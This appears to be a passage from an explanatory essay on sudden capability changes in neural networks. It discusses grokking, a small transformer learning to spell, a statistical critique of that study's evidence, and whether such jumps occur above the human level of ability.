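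With 97 numbers there are 9,409 possible addition problems. A network can memorise the answer to each training example, or it can learn a rule that works for all of them, for instance by placing the numbers around a circle and adding by rotation. Memorising is quicker, but training usually includes a slight pressure to keep parameters small, and the rule can fit the examples with smaller parameters. This pressure continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples and gradually favours the rule.

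Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel worked out the theory for a simple two-layer network. In the earlier picture of a ball in a valley, this network has two valleys, one for memorising and one for the rule. As conditions change, the second valley becomes the deeper one and the network moves into it. Water freezes through the same kind of transition, so "phase transition" is more than a loose comparison here.

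Circuits for the rule are already forming while accuracy on new sums is still flat, before it jumps. A researcher who could measure these circuits could predict the jump.

Like the copying circuit, grokking is a change during training. The network's size and data stay the same, so a graph of ability against size would not show the jump. Grokking is evidence that a developer can transform what a model can do just by training it longer, and that the training loss may not predict the change, because it is already close to zero. The network discovers a rule that a schoolchild can learn in a few minutes.

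### A small model learns to spell

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, published in November 2025, also reports its own experiment, in which a model with 3.6 million parameters learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time from about 1.1 million characters of text. The experiment ran five times with different random seeds.

Between the 230th and 250th steps of training, several measures changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell. The model had been writing "y" and "yo" and began to write "you". The ordinary loss curves showed nothing unusual at that point.

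The study relies most on how regularly correct words appeared. It divided the output into blocks of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their average. Rare events that occur independently and at random give a ratio close to 1. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and fell below it, while the ratio for misspelled words rose from below 1 to near 1. The study interprets this swap as a reorganisation.

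A simpler explanation is that each word is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has mean $21q$ and variance $21q(1-q)$, so the ratio of variance to mean is $1-q$. For misspelled words, the ratio is $q$. When 10% of words are correct, the ratio is 0.9 for correct words and 0.1 for misspelled ones, and when 90% are correct, the two figures swap. The swap would therefore happen in any model that learned to spell, whether quickly or slowly.

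The rise in word length and the fall in misspellings are better evidence that something changed fairly fast. But the study used only one model, so it can't show what happens as models get larger. It does give another example of a change in behaviour that isn't visible in the loss curve.

### Where these changes lie

To demonstrate claim C, a study needs a scale variable, a measure that doesn't itself create jumps, and a change that is sharp relative to the trend on both sides and occurs above the level of the best people. These cases most clearly fail the requirement that the change occur above that level.

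| Change | What increased | Level compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Model size | Below a careful person with a pencil |
| MMLU | Model size, or training that lowered the loss | From guessing to well below experts |
| 40-digit addition | Layers or width | Within reach of a patient person with a pencil |
| Copying circuits | Training data | Within reach of a child |
| Grokking | Training time | Within reach of a schoolchild |
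| Spelling words | Training time | Below a child who can read |

On MMLU, the best models in the 2022 collection got about two thirds of the questions right, and the test's designers estimated that experts would get about 90%. Wei and colleagues counted an ability as present once a model scored well above chance, a much lower standard than matching a skilled person.

Only the first three changes in the table involve model size. Strict scoring explains much of the first, and learning the answer format may explain the second. The third comes closest to meeting the other conditions, because Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure and many seeds and still found that the skill appeared suddenly once the network reached a minimum size. But this change involves only one skill in a very small network.

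None of these studies was designed to look for a transition at or above the limit of human ability, and none found one. Such a study would need a series of models that differ only in scale, several copies of each, and a task on which the best people leave plenty of room for improvement. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't meet these requirements, because the models came from different developers and used different methods, and people can solve every game.

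New abilities have appeared at many different scales, spanning more than four orders of magnitude of training computation. In 2022 even the largest models still did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues expected some of these abilities to emerge in larger models. Some skills that no person has might likewise appear fairly suddenly in future systems. But no evidence so far suggests that sudden gains cluster just above the human range, and if they are scattered, overall progress would be steady.

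A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out an abrupt gain in ability beyond the human range. Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's predictions requires an ability that no person has, such as factoring a 50-digit number at a glance. If the model suddenly gained this ability and its loss on those predictions fell by 20 bits, its average loss would fall by only 0.0002 bits. Predicting text written by people rarely requires superhuman ability, so loss is an especially poor guide to abilities above the human level.

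Zhao and colleagues observed something similar directly. Across 80 copies of a model, the loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster, while the loss on MMLU questions separated into distinct groups. The copies predicted text almost equally well, but only some could answer the questions.

A smooth loss curve is better evidence against a change that improves a large share of a model's predictions at once. The copying circuit was such a change, and it lowered the loss on later words in a text by about a quarter of a nat, which is easy to see. Scaling curves for loss now cover more than seven orders of magnitude of computation and show no comparable break.
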